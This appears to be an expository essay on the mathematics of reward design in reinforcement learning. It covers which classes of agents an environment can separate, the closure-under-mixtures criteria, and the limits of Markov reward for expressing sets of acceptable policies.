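Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, used similar mathematics to argue that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce an artificial general intelligence. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any given number. Alexander argued that real numbers therefore can't accurately measure structures without this property, and that an artificial general intelligence should be able to handle tasks whose rewards have such a structure. The tie-break set is a small example of the mathematical difficulty,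 but it is not evidence for the prediction about reinforcement learning, which depends on what a general intelligence must be able to do.

### How serious the exception is

Geometers have long studied hemispaces, which are convex sets whose complements are also convex. In *Characterization of tropical hemispaces by (P,R)-decompositions*, Katz, Nitica and Sergeev (2012) attribute the description of ordinary hemispaces in finitely many dimensions to Lassak and to Martínez-Legaz and Singer, who used lexicographic order.

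*Characterizations of Faces of Convex Sets in Infinite-dimensional Vector Spaces* (Gorokhovik, 2025) uses "step-affine" functions to describe one main type. A step-affine function equals a first function wherever that is not zero, a second function where the first is zero, and so on. For the tie-break set, the first function is P(*a*) − 1/2 and the second is P(*b*) − 1/4, and the members are the agents for which the step-affine function is positive.

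Khovanskii (2022), in *Total order compatible with addition on commutative semigroups*, proves that for any convex set in finitely many dimensions and any point outside it, there are coordinates in which every element of the set is lexicographically greater than the point. A linear threshold on the first coordinate can therefore fail to separate them only when some elements tie with the point, and the later coordinates break those ties. The proof starts with a hyperplane through the point that has the whole set on one side. If part of the set lies in the hyperplane, the proof repeats the step there. Each repetition lowers the dimension by one, so the process ends after finitely many steps.

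Much of this literature uses "separate" in a weaker sense. *Convexity from order* (Scott, 2026) contrasts lexicographic separation with separation by a flat slice. Lexicographic separation divides the whole space into two convex parts that do not overlap, while separation by a flat slice allows the two sets to touch or even share points on the slice. In the weaker sense, the environment that gives 1 for *a* does separate the tie-break set, because every member has V of at least 1/2 and every non-member has V of at most 1/2, with ties only at 1/2.

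In finitely many dimensions, a hyperplane can always separate two convex sets in this weaker sense if they share no point. A designer can use this when membership depends only on what agents do after a finite set of histories and the available rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The designer can send each relevant sequence of percepts with some probability and then reward the agent according to its actions. This lets the designer make V proportional to any linear function of the relevant coordinates, plus a constant. So for such a class, the two closures guarantee an environment in which a member and a non-member can have the same V only at the threshold.

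The tie-break set becomes separable if the tie-break is dropped. This leaves the set of agents with P(*a*) above 1/2, and changes membership only for agents with P(*a*) exactly 1/2. No comparably small change makes the set with P(*a*) from 0.4 to 0.6 separable, because non-members lie on both sides of it.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to classes that depend on infinitely many histories. Scott notes that in infinitely many dimensions, the usual separation theorem needs a further assumption, roughly that a set has an interior. Gorokhovik lists a type of convex set with convex complement that exists only in infinite dimensions. The theorem of Alexander and colleagues avoids these complications because it assumes discernability.

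The same geometry applies when a designer wants the members to be exactly the optimal agents. The threshold must then be the highest V that any agent reaches, and a mixture reaches it only if all of its parts do. So mixing a member with a non-member must always give a non-member. The set of agents with P(*a*) above 1/2 is separable but fails this condition, because mixing nine parts "always *a*" with one part "always *b*" gives a member with P(*a*) = 0.9. Therefore, no environment makes exactly that set of agents optimal.

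Geometers call a convex subset that passes this stricter test a face. A face is exposed if it consists of all the points that maximize a single linear function, and not every face is exposed. Gorokhovik recovers an earlier result of Martínez-Legaz that, in finitely many dimensions, any face can be picked out by maximizing a finite sequence of linear functions, each over the points that remain after maximizing the ones before it.

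### Reversing the order and moving the threshold

A separating environment may rank every member of the set below every non-member. An example shows how changing the sign of every reward can fail to reverse this order.

In one example, the environment's first percept is a blank observation with a reward of 1. The environment then gives a reward of −1 if the agent plays *a* and 0 otherwise. An agent that plays *a* with probability *p* after the first percept therefore has value V = 1 − *p*. The target set is the agents with *p* > 1/2, so members score below 1/2 and non-members score 1/2 or more.

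If we reverse the sign of every reward, the first percept carries a reward of −1, and playing *a* earns 1. V is now −1 plus the probability that the agent plays *a* after a first reward of −1. That probability may be unrelated to *p*. An agent that plays *a* after a reward of 1 and *b* after a reward of −1 is a member, but it earns −1, the lowest possible total. An agent that does the opposite is a non-member and earns 0, the highest. This agrees with Alexander and Hutter's theorem about dual agents, since the dual of a member need not be a member.

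A different method works if the available rewards are −1, 0 and 1 and the separating environment has a finite horizon, meaning that it gives no reward after some fixed number *N* of percepts. The new environment sends the first *N* percepts exactly as the old one did, rewards included, so every agent acts with the same probabilities as before. It then adds further rewards that depend on what has happened so far but not on any later action, so an agent's reactions to them cannot affect its total reward.

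To reverse the order, let R be the sum of the first *N* rewards, a whole number between −*N* and *N*. The environment then gives a further reward of −2R, spread over as many percepts as needed. The total becomes R − 2R = −R, so every agent's V changes sign.

To move a threshold *c* to zero, the environment adds *N* percepts, each carrying a reward of −1 (or 1, if *c* is negative) with probability |*c*|/*N* and 0 otherwise. This subtracts *c* from every agent's V. In the example, reversing the order changes V to *p* − 1 and the threshold to −1/2. Moving the threshold to zero then gives V = *p* − 1/2, which is positive for members and zero or less for non-members.

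If the only available rewards are 0 and 1, the designer can still reverse the order by giving a further reward of 2(*N* − R), which makes the total 2*N* − R. But no total can then be negative, so a threshold at zero can only separate agents with a total of zero from agents with a positive total.

The method works only if there is a last action that matters, after which the environment can make a final correction. If an environment gives −1 the first time an agent plays *a*, however late, there is no such point, and any earlier correction becomes part of the history that agents respond to.

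### Almost no set is separable

A counting argument shows that separable sets are rare. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so the finite histories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An environment assigns finitely many probabilities to each history, so it can be written as a sequence of real numbers, and there are no more such sequences than real numbers. Each separable set is determined by an environment, a threshold, a side of the threshold, and whether the threshold itself is included, so there are no more separable sets than real numbers.

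With at least two actions, there are as many agents as real numbers, even if equivalent agents count as one, because P(*a*) can take any value from 0 to 1. Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than elements. There are therefore more sets of agents than separable sets, and there are as many non-separable sets as sets of agents in total.

In the environment where V = P(*a*), any collection of numbers between 0 and 1 determines a discernable set. There are therefore as many discernable sets as sets of agents, so the same argument doesn't show that discernable sets are rare.

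The count is also of limited use to a designer, because nearly all the sets it rules out have no finite description, so nobody could ask for them. The closures are the useful test for a class that someone can describe.

### Ruling out every environment at once

Alexander and colleagues compare this use of their theorem to the pumping lemma, a standard tool in the theory of computation. In this theory, a language is a set of strings of symbols, and it is regular if a machine with a finite number of states can recognize it. According to the lemma, every sufficiently long string in a regular language has a non-empty stretch near its beginning that one can repeat any number of times, and the resulting string will still be in the language.

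The language of strings made of some number of *x*'s followed by equally many *y*'s doesn't have this property. In a long enough string, the stretch near the beginning consists only of *x*'s, so repeating it gives the string more *x*'s than *y*'s. This proves, without examining any machines, that no finite-state machine recognizes the language.

To prove that a class isn't separable, it is enough to find members whose mixture is a non-member, or non-members whose mixture is a member. For the class of agents with P(*a*) from 0.4 to 0.6, choosing between two non-members with a fair coin can produce a member. This proves that no environment separates the class, even one with long horizons, elaborate observations or probabilities that no program can compute.

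Both tests give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. Some non-regular languages satisfy the pumping lemma, and the tie-break set satisfies both closures without being separable. To prove that a class is separable, a designer still has to find an environment that discerns it, and the closures don't show how to find one.

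## Testing particular classes of agents

Alexander and colleagues prove their theorem but don't apply it to particular classes, so the verdicts in this table are deductions from it. In two rows, the deciding step is one of their own arguments. In every row except the last, a class also includes any agent equivalent to one that fits its description.

| Class of agents | Closed under mixtures | Complement closed | Separable | Deciding step |
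|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deterministic agent | yes | yes | yes | deduction |
| One agent that sometimes acts at random | yes | no | no | Alexander and colleagues |
| All deterministic agents | no | yes | no | deduction |
| Agents that act the same if every reward changes sign | yes | no | no | Alexander and colleagues |
| Agents that ignore rewards | yes | no | no | deduction |
| Computable agents | no | no | no | deduction |
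| Agents certain to play only *a* from their hundredth action on | yes | yes | yes | deduction |
| Agents certain to settle on *a* for good | yes | yes | no | deduction |
| Agents certain to keep returning to *a* while all percepts are blank | yes | yes | yes | deduction |
| Agents certain to type out a program for themselves | no | no | no | deduction |
| Any class with one of two equivalent agents but not the other | varies | varies | no | deduction |

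The last row needs no further proof, because no environment gives equivalent agents different totals.

### A single deterministic agent

Suppose the target is one deterministic agent and the available rewards are 0 and 1. The environment below gives the target a higher V than any agent not equivalent to it.

The first percept carries a random observation and, with probability 1/2, a reward of 1. After the agent's *t*-th action, the environment sends another random observation and a reward. This reward is 1 with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$ if all the agent's actions so far are the ones the target would have taken, and with half that probability otherwise.

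Suppose an agent first departs from the target at action *t*. From then on its chance of a reward is half what it would have been, and the lost chances add up to $2^{-(t+2)}+2^{-(t+3)}+\dots=2^{-(t+1)}$. If $d_t$ is the probability that the first departure comes at action *t*, then

$$V = 1-\sum_{t\ge 1} d_t\,2^{-(t+1)}.$$

The target has V = 1. Any agent that is not equivalent to it gives positive probability to a different action after some history that is possible for the target. Throughout the shortest such history, the agent follows the target with certainty, and the environment sends the percepts in that history with positive probability. Some $d_t$ is therefore positive, so V is below 1.

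The proof requires every percept to have positive probability after every history, because an agent's behaviour after percepts that never occur can't affect V. If the reward set contains other numbers, the environment can give those rewards too, with tiny probabilities that don't depend on the agent's actions.

The target's advantage can be very small. An agent that copies the target for nine actions and then deviates with certainty has V = 1 − 1/2048. Since no environment can guarantee a margin, small advantages like this are unavoidable.

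The environment also has to contain a copy of the target. Anyone with a program that computes the environment's probabilities could recover the target by checking which action after each history gives the higher chance of reward. So such an environment is computable only if the target is.

For most deterministic agents, no computable environment can separate the agent from all others. An environment that separates one agent from all others must give it either the strictly highest total reward or the strictly lowest, so each environment can do this for at most two agents. Each computable environment needs a program, so there are only as many of them as whole numbers. With at least two actions, there are as many deterministic agents as infinite sequences of actions, which is a larger infinity.

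### A single agent that acts at random

Now suppose the target agent is not deterministic, so after some history *h* that it can reach, it gives two actions probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Shifting a small amount of probability from the first action to the second produces one neighbour of the target, and shifting the same amount the other way produces another. For example, if the target chooses its first action by a fair coin toss between *a* and *b*, the neighbours might choose *a* first with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 and otherwise act as the target does.

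Alexander and colleagues prove that the equal mixture of these neighbours produces each history with the same probability as the original agent. The neighbours act identically before *h*, so each still has a weight of 1/2 when *h* occurs, and their action probabilities at *h* average to the original agent's. The weights may shift after *h*, but this has no effect because the neighbours act identically then too.

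The mixture of the two neighbours is equivalent to the target, although neither neighbour is. The complement of the class is therefore not closed under mixtures, and the class is not separable.

The class isn't discernable either. In any environment, either the neighbours have equal totals and tie with the target, or one scores above the target and the other below. In the second case, a third agent that doesn't lie on the straight line through the neighbours, in the coordinates $P^{\pi}(h)$, may tie with the target. If it doesn't, mixing it in the right proportion with the neighbour whose total is on the other side of the target's gives the target's total. The mixture lies off the line, so it is not equivalent to the target.

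Alexander and colleagues use the pair of neighbours to prove that every strict local maximum or minimum is deterministic when an agent's score is a weighted sum of its V in computable environments, with no negative weights. They define the distance between two agents as the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between the probabilities they give to any action after any history. An agent is a strict local maximum if every non-equivalent agent within some distance of it has a lower score, and a strict local minimum if every such agent has a higher score. A random agent can be neither, because its score is the average of its two neighbours' scores, so the neighbours can't both score lower or both score higher than it does, however close they are to it.

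They conclude from this that people trying to optimize agents gain nothing by giving them genuine random number generators, such as expensive ones based on quantum mechanics. Random agents can still score well. In an environment that gives a reward of 1 for opening with either *a* or *b*, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two is optimal, but so are many others.

The environment for a single deterministic agent gives a partial converse. If the agent is computable, it is the strict maximum of a score that puts all its weight on that environment. So a computable agent is deterministic if and only if it is a strict local maximum of some score.

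Being the best agent in one environment is a much stronger property than being undominated across many. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This includes random agents, although no environment can make a random agent the only best one.

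### All deterministic agents

No environment separates the class of deterministic agents, even though a designer can reward any one of them and might want to reward them all, perhaps because predictable behaviour is easier to check. The class can't be separated because it is not closed under mixtures. "Always *a*" and "always *b*" are both deterministic, but their equal mixture chooses its first action at random.

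The set of agents that are not deterministic is closed under mixing. If one part of a mixture can reach a history and then choose between two actions at random, so can the mixture. The deterministic agents are the corners of the space of agents. They do not form a convex set, but the rest of the space does.

Discernability also fails for deterministic agents. Given three deterministic agents, no two of them equivalent, there are two cases in any environment. If two of the agents have the same total, their mixture also has it, and that mixture is not deterministic. If all three totals differ, one lies strictly between the other two, and some non-deterministic mixture of the agents with the highest and lowest totals matches it.

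Alexander and Pedersen use mixtures of agents to prove that no method can convert every random agent into a deterministic one while preserving which agents do better than others, if rewards are whole numbers and the converted agents run in deterministic environments. Suppose one agent outscores another in some environment. Mixtures of the two that give the better agent weights of 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on have higher and higher totals, but all score below a mixture that gives it a weight of 2/3. The converted agents would have to keep this order. Their totals would all be whole numbers, though, and whole numbers can't keep rising forever while staying below another whole number.

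### Agents that don't respond to rewards

Alexander and colleagues call an agent self-dual if it equals its own dual, meaning that reversing the sign of every reward in its history doesn't change how it acts. This definition requires a reward set that contains −*r* whenever it contains *r*. An agent that ignores rewards is self-dual, but so is an agent that plays *a* whenever its last two rewards were equal and *b* otherwise, since reversing the signs of both rewards doesn't affect whether they are equal.

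They prove that the equal mixture of any agent with its dual is self-dual. Reversing every sign swaps the agent and its dual, which leaves the mixture unchanged because their weights are equal. They also prove that, up to equivalence, every self-dual agent is such a mixture, and compare this to the fact that every even function is the average of *g*(*x*) and *g*(−*x*) for some *g*.

Let the rewards be −1, 0 and 1. Suppose an agent first plays *a* if its first reward is 1, *b* if that reward is −1, and either action with equal probability if it is 0. After that, it always plays *a*. Its dual is the same except that it swaps *a* and *b* in the first two cases. Neither agent is self-dual, but their equal mixture is. The complement of the class of self-dual agents is therefore not closed under mixture, so no environment separates the self-dual agents.

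The same pair shows that a designer can't reward exactly the agents that ignore rewards. Both agents respond to the first reward, but in opposite ways, so their mixture doesn't respond at all. It chooses its first action by a fair coin toss whatever that reward is, and then plays *a* forever.

An intelligence measure can still give all such agents the same score. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up V over computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Alexander and Hutter showed that if each environment has the same weight as its counterpart with the signs of the rewards reversed, every reward-ignoring agent scores 0. An agent that always repeats one action may do well in some environment, but it does equally badly in the reversed one, so the two values cancel.

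Alexander and colleagues add that a weighted score gives 0 to every self-dual agent if and only if every agent's score is the negative of its dual's. If every self-dual agent scores 0, then so does the equal mixture of any agent and its dual, because that mixture is self-dual. The mixture's score is the average of the two agents' scores, so one must be the negative of the other. Conversely, if every agent's score is the negative of its dual's, then a self-dual agent's score equals its own negative and must be 0.

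However, mixtures of agents with positive and negative scores can also score 0. Most of these mixtures respond to rewards, so a score of 0 doesn't identify the agents that ignore rewards.

An exercise in Alexander and Hutter's paper applies similar reasoning to agents whose actions have been relabelled. This suggests one more class, the agents that stay the same when the labels *a* and *b* are swapped. The swap turns "always *a*" into "always *b*" and the reverse, so neither is in the class, but their equal mixture is. The class is therefore not separable from the rest.

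### Computable agents

An agent is computable if a program can calculate its action probabilities after any history to any desired accuracy. Every agent that could run on a computer with enough time and memory and a source of random numbers is computable.

Because there are more real numbers than programs, there is a number *w* between 0 and 1 that no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. A mixture of "always *a*" with weight *w* and "always *b*" with weight 1 − *w* takes *a* as its first action with probability *w*, so the mixture is not computable, even though both of its parts are. The class of computable agents is therefore not closed under mixtures, and no environment separates it.

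Even when strange weights are excluded, the complement of the class of computable agents is not closed under mixtures, though the class itself is. Alexander and Pedersen work with agents whose probabilities are all rational and mix them only with rational weights. In this setting, an agent is computable if a program can output its probabilities exactly, and any mixture of computable agents is also computable.

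To see why, take an infinite sequence of *a*'s and *b*'s that no program can generate. One agent plays *a* until it first receives a certain observation. If this happens in round *t*, it responds with the *t*-th letter of the sequence and then plays *a* forever. A second agent does the same with the two letters exchanged. Neither is computable, because a program for either could be used to generate the sequence. Their equal mixture is easy to program, because it plays *a* until the observation arrives, responds with *a* or *b* according to a fair coin toss, and then plays *a* forever.

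### Settling on an action for good

Suppose a designer wants agents that play only *a* from their hundredth action on. To get them, the designer can slightly modify the environment for a single deterministic agent. The chance of a reward after the *t*-th action is $2^{-(t+1)}$ as long as the agent has played only *a* from its hundredth action on, and half that otherwise. Only agents certain to play this way have V = 1. The same construction works for any other starting point.

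Without a deadline, the class consists of the agents that are certain to settle on *a* eventually, meaning that whatever percepts they receive, with probability 1 they play other actions only finitely many times. Both closures hold because, for given percepts, a mixture's chance of settling is the weighted average of its parts' chances. If all the parts are certain to settle, so is the mixture. If even one part is not, then for some percepts its chance is below 1, and so is the mixture's.

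Yet no environment separates the class. Suppose one did, with the members on top and a threshold at *c*. (If the members are at the bottom, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed.)

The threshold can't be strict. If the members were exactly the agents with V > *c*, we could take any member and mix in a non-member with a very small weight. The mixture's V would still be above *c*, so it would have to be a member. But it has some chance of acting as the non-member, so it isn't certain to settle.

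So the members must be exactly the agents with V ≥ *c*. An agent that ignores all percepts and plays a fixed sequence of actions is a member if the sequence contains only finitely many actions other than *a*. For such agents, the expected reward over the first *t* rounds, $V_t$, depends only on the first *t* actions, and V is the limit of $V_t$.

We can use this to build a sequence that never settles but still has V ≥ *c*:

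1. The sequence *aaa*… settles, so its V is at least *c*, and at some round its $V_t$ is above *c* − 1. Keep the actions up to that round and then play *b*.
2. If the agent now played *a* forever, it would settle, so V would again be at least *c*. At some later round $V_t$ would be above *c* − 1/2. Keep the actions up to that round and play *b* again.
3. Continue in the same way with *c* − 1/3, *c* − 1/4 and so on.

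The resulting sequence contains infinitely many *b*'s, so the agent that plays it is not a member. But its $V_t$ is above *c* − 1/*n* at the *n*-th checkpoint, for every *n*. Because the environment is admissible, $V_t$ converges to the agent's V, which must therefore be at least *c*. This contradicts the assumption that only members have V ≥ *c*.

In topological terms, each $V_t$ is a continuous function on the space of action sequences, because it depends on only finitely many actions, and V is the pointwise limit of these functions. V is at least *c* exactly when, for every *n* and every round *N*, there is a later round with $V_t$ > *c* − 1/*n*. For given *n* and *N*, finitely many actions are enough to confirm that such a round exists, so the sequences that have one form an open set. The set of sequences with V ≥ *c* is therefore a countable intersection of open sets, and the construction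 shows that the set of sequences that settle on *a* is not such an intersection.

The tie-break set in the previous section also satisfied both closures without being separable, but a designer could drop the tie-break and lose very little. The settling class is not separable for a different reason, which arises only when the interaction never ends. Up to any given round, an agent that is about to settle and an agent that will keep returning to *b* forever may have behaved identically.

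An environment can reward some conditions on the infinite future. Suppose an environment sends blank percepts with reward 0, except that each *a* earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 until the first such reward arrives. After that there are no more rewards. If *N* is the number of times the agent would play *a* while seeing only blanks, then V is 1 minus the average of $2^{-N}$, where $2^{-N}$ counts as 0 if *N* is infinite. V equals 1 only for agents certain to play *a* infinitely often as long as every percept is blank, so this class is separable. The class of agents that eventually play only *a* is still not separable, even if we consider only blank percepts, because the proof used agents that ignore percepts.

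### Agents that design agents

Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asked whether an environment can give agents an incentive to design agents. He was replying to *Reward is enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton conjectured that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agents could lead to artificial general intelligence. Alexander argued that a general intelligence should be able to design such agents because humans can, so the conjecture requires rewards that can produce this skill. He thought that checking one skill at a time would never end, because agents that can learn chess should also be able to design agents that learn chess, then agents that design those agents, and so on.

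Alexander's answer was a conditional yes. Let *f* be a function that assigns a number to every agent. In his environment, the agent must type the code of a "child" agent and a proof that the code defines an agent, using exactly *k* actions for a pseudo-random number *k*. The reward is the value of *f* for the child, or −1 if the submission is invalid. The environment then chooses a new *k* and repeats the task. If *f* accurately measures how good an agent is, this seems to reward designing good agents.

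The proof is needed because no program can decide, for every piece of code, whether it defines an agent. The number of actions is fixed to prevent the parent from producing many simple children. Suppose that a child worth 1 takes ten actions to type, that no child is worth more than 2, and that any child worth more than 1 takes at least a hundred actions. If the parent could choose the number of actions, it would earn more by typing the simple child repeatedly than by typing a better one.

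The difficulty is finding *f*. Legg and Hutter's measure is not computable, and Alexander was unsure whether the computable alternatives capture what Silver and colleagues mean by a powerful agent. He suggested running existing agents in the environment with some of these measures, though he doubted the results would be dramatic.

The environment he describes is not admissible, because the task repeats forever and the rewards can add up without limit. A version with a single task and a bounded *f* is admissible. It can give a reward of 1 with a probability based on the child's score, so that V rises in proportion to the expected score. This separates agents whose expected score is above any chosen threshold from the rest. The agents above the threshold can include one that usually types nonsense but occasionally designs an excellent child.

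Alexander also considered the shortcut of picking an existing agent's code and rewarding the parent for typing it word for word. He accepted that this would give agents an incentive to type the code, but not to use the ingenuity needed to design an agent. He compared it to an environment that teaches one fixed chess strategy, which nobody would describe as teaching chess. The same objection applies to the environment for a single deterministic agent. It rewards exactly the target agent, but the designer must already have that agent to build the environment.

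He thinks it would also be unreliable to reward some other task that seems to require designing an agent, because a clever agent might find a way to do the task without designing one.

Finally, Alexander asked whether an environment could reward agents for typing their own source code, and tentatively concluded that none could. He imagined an environment that displays a program on every turn and promises a reward for acting differently from the agent with that code. If the program is the agent's own, the agent can't comply. He argued that no agent can know both its own code and that the code defines an agent, because it could then safely run the code to find out what it was about to do, and do something else. He described these remarks as informal speculation that needed more work.

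If agents may act at random, the theorem shows that no environment separates the class of agents that are certain to begin by typing a program that computes their own action probabilities. Such agents exist, because it is possible to write a program that prints its own text. One might type its own code and then play *a* forever, and another might type its own code and then play *b* forever. Their equal mixture types one of these two programs, but neither program computes the mixture's action probabilities, so the mixture is outside the class. The class is therefore not closed under mixtures, as it would have to be for an environment to separate it. Alexander defined agents as deterministic functions, which excludes the mixture, so this argument doesn't settle the question as he asked it.

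## Finite decision processes and sets of acceptable policies

So far, the designer could choose every part of the environment, and agents could use the whole history. Much of reinforcement learning uses a more restricted model, the finite Markov decision process. It has finitely many states and actions, and an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* moves to each possible next state with a fixed probability. "Markov" means this probability depends only on *s* and *a*, not on how the agent reached *s*. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state and action (some definitions add the next state), and a policy chooses actions based only on the current state.

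The states, transition probabilities, start state and discount factor γ are now given, and the designer chooses only a reward R(*s*, *a*) for each state and action. V is now the expected discounted total reward from the start state, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

### Occupancy vectors

The occupancy vector of a policy π has one entry for each pair of a state and an action, namely the discounted number of times the pair is expected to occur:

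$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Each time the pair occurs, at some step *t*, it adds $\gamma^t R(s,a)$ to the total. Collecting these contributions pair by pair gives

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,\rho^{\pi}(s,a).$$

V is therefore a linear function of the occupancy vector, and the rewards are its coefficients. Two policies with the same occupancy vector have the same V under every Markov reward.

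Exactly one pair occurs at each step, so the entries of any occupancy vector add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a short proof of this. The discounted number of visits to a state equals the discounted number of arrivals from any state, including itself, plus 1 if it is the start state. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses these equations to define the set of possible occupancy vectors, each of which belongs to some policy. Dividing each entry by the sum of the entries for the same state gives the policy's probability of taking that action there.

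The set of occupancy vectors is a polytope, a solid with flat sides, possibly in many dimensions, because finitely many linear equations and inequalities define it and its vectors have a fixed sum. If an agent picks one of several policies at random and follows it throughout, its occupancy vector is the average of theirs, weighted by the chance of picking each, because the probabilities of each history average in the same way. Some memoryless policy has the same occupancy vector, though it may behave quite differently from the mixture.

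### Acceptable and unacceptable policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward. One kind of task they considered is a set of acceptable policies, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and those outside the set count as bad.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" defines two ways for a reward to express a set of acceptable policies. In the equal-value version, all the good policies are optimal and no bad policy is. In the range version, the good policies may differ in V as long as each has a higher V than every bad policy. The range version corresponds to separation with the members on top, restricted to deterministic policies.

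The main theorem of "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" is that for some decision processes and some sets of policies, no Markov reward can express which policies are acceptable. The paper proves the same limit for two richer kinds of task: a partial ordering of policies and a partial ordering of sequences of states and actions.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) revisits this result while comparing ways to represent goals, and classes several of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Its informal restatement of the result, that every finite process has a set of policies that no Markov reward expresses, is too strong. In a process with a single state, each deterministic policy repeats one action, so a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set.

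### Choosing *a*₁ in exactly one state

The example behind the theorem has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The policy $\pi_{ij}$ plays $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$. The good policies are $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, which each play $a_1$ in exactly one state.

Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$, either action moves it to the other state, and γ = 0.9. The agent is in $s_0$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, discounted visits. The total for both states is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so $s_1$ has about 4.74.

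| Policy | $s_0$, $a_1$ | $s_0$, $a_2$ | $s_1$, $a_1$ | $s_1$, $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ (bad) | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| $\pi_{12}$ (good) | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| $\pi_{21}$ (good) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| $\pi_{22}$ (bad) | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The two good rows add up to the same vector as the two bad rows. Since V is linear, every Markov reward satisfies

$$V^{\pi_{12}}+V^{\pi_{21}}=V^{\pi_{11}}+V^{\pi_{22}}.$$

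Rewards are given for particular actions in particular states, and the two bad policies together collect the same rewards as the two good ones, in different combinations. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the good policies can't both score above both bad ones. If both good policies are optimal, the bad ones must be optimal too.

The result doesn't depend on these transitions. Abel and colleagues note that the equal-value version is impossible for any transition probabilities and discount factor, and their reasoning about policy improvement extends to the range version. If a policy isn't optimal from every state, changing its action in some single state raises its value there and lowers it nowhere. Any such change to $\pi_{12}$ or $\pi_{21}$ produces a bad policy whose V is at least as high as the original's. If instead both good policies are optimal from every state, then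 both actions are optimal in both states, so the bad policies are optimal too.

A more natural task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" in a grid world. The four acceptable policies each move in one direction (left, right, up or down) in every state, and no Markov reward ranks exactly these four above all other policies.

The two versions give different results when the good set is $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, and only $\pi_{22}$ ("always $a_2$") is bad. A reward of 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ satisfies the range version, because the good policies total 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the bad one totals 0. No reward satisfies the equal-value version, because if the three good policies have the same V, then by the equation above $\pi_{22}$ has that V too.

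### Paying for the pattern with a longer memory

A reward that depends on history solves the original problem. The agent earns 1 whenever its action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. The states alternate, so $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ switch actions at every step and have V = 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ never switch and have V = 0.

This reward also works if agents may act at random and use the whole history. No agent can get more than 9, and only agents certain to alternate from the first step get that much. Up to equivalence, these agents are the two good policies and the lotteries that pick one of them at the start. Such a lottery still produces the pattern in every run, so the obstacle to rewarding the pattern is the Markov restriction rather than the mixing.

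Suppose three agents act at random. The first picks one of the good policies uniformly at random and follows it. The second does the same with the bad policies. The third chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. All three have the occupancy vector (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37), so every Markov reward gives them equal totals, whereas the reward for switching gives them 9, 0 and 4.5 respectively.

A history-dependent reward helps only if a single run can contain both choices. Suppose the start state instead leads to one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2, and the agent stays in that room forever. The target is again the policies that play $a_1$ in exactly one room. Even if the reward depends on the whole history, V is the average of two numbers, one for each room, and each number depends only on the policy's action in that room. The values of the good policies therefore again have the same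 sum as those of the bad policies. The lottery over the good policies is equivalent to the lottery over the bad ones, since both give equal chances of playing $a_1$ forever or $a_2$ forever in either room. Here the impossibility does come from mixing policies by lottery, and no choice of reward can remove it while the transitions stay the same.

Abel and colleagues concentrated on Markov rewards because these can represent the immediate worth of a state of affairs intuitively and are standard in reinforcement learning. They also doubted that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. They added that such rewards raise a new question, whether the state space would have to change to keep the Markov property.

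One common answer is to add memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines a reward as a function of the whole sequence of states and actions, with Markov reward as a special case. A reward machine is a finite automaton that changes state in response to events in the environment and outputs the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the automaton keeps enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so standard learning algorithms apply.

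The policy then has to take the machine's state into account, so *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines policies on pairs of an environment state and a machine state. In the switching example, the machine only has to store the last action. This gives five combined states (the start, and each of $s_0$ and $s_1$ with either last action) and 32 deterministic policies instead of 4.

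*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies the related inverse problem of finding a reward machine that makes a given policy optimal when the policy's actions may depend on the history of states. More than one machine can do this, so the paper groups machines whose optimal policies produce the same behaviour, and calls a machine minimal if no other in its group has fewer nodes.

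### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

For any finite process and any set of acceptable policies, the procedure of Abel and colleagues either returns a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It first computes the occupancy vectors of the good policies and of the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. It then solves a linear program, which finds the rewards that give the largest margin ε under linear constraints. In the equal-value version, all good policies must have the same V, and every fringe policy must have a V at least ε lower. The rewards also need fixed bounds, since otherwise doubling them all would double ε. If the largest possible ε is positive, the procedure returns the rewards that achieve it.

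In the two-state example, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ make up the fringe. Each must score at least ε less than the good policies, so their sum must be at least 2ε less than the good policies' sum. But the sums are equal, so ε can't be positive and the procedure reports that no reward exists.

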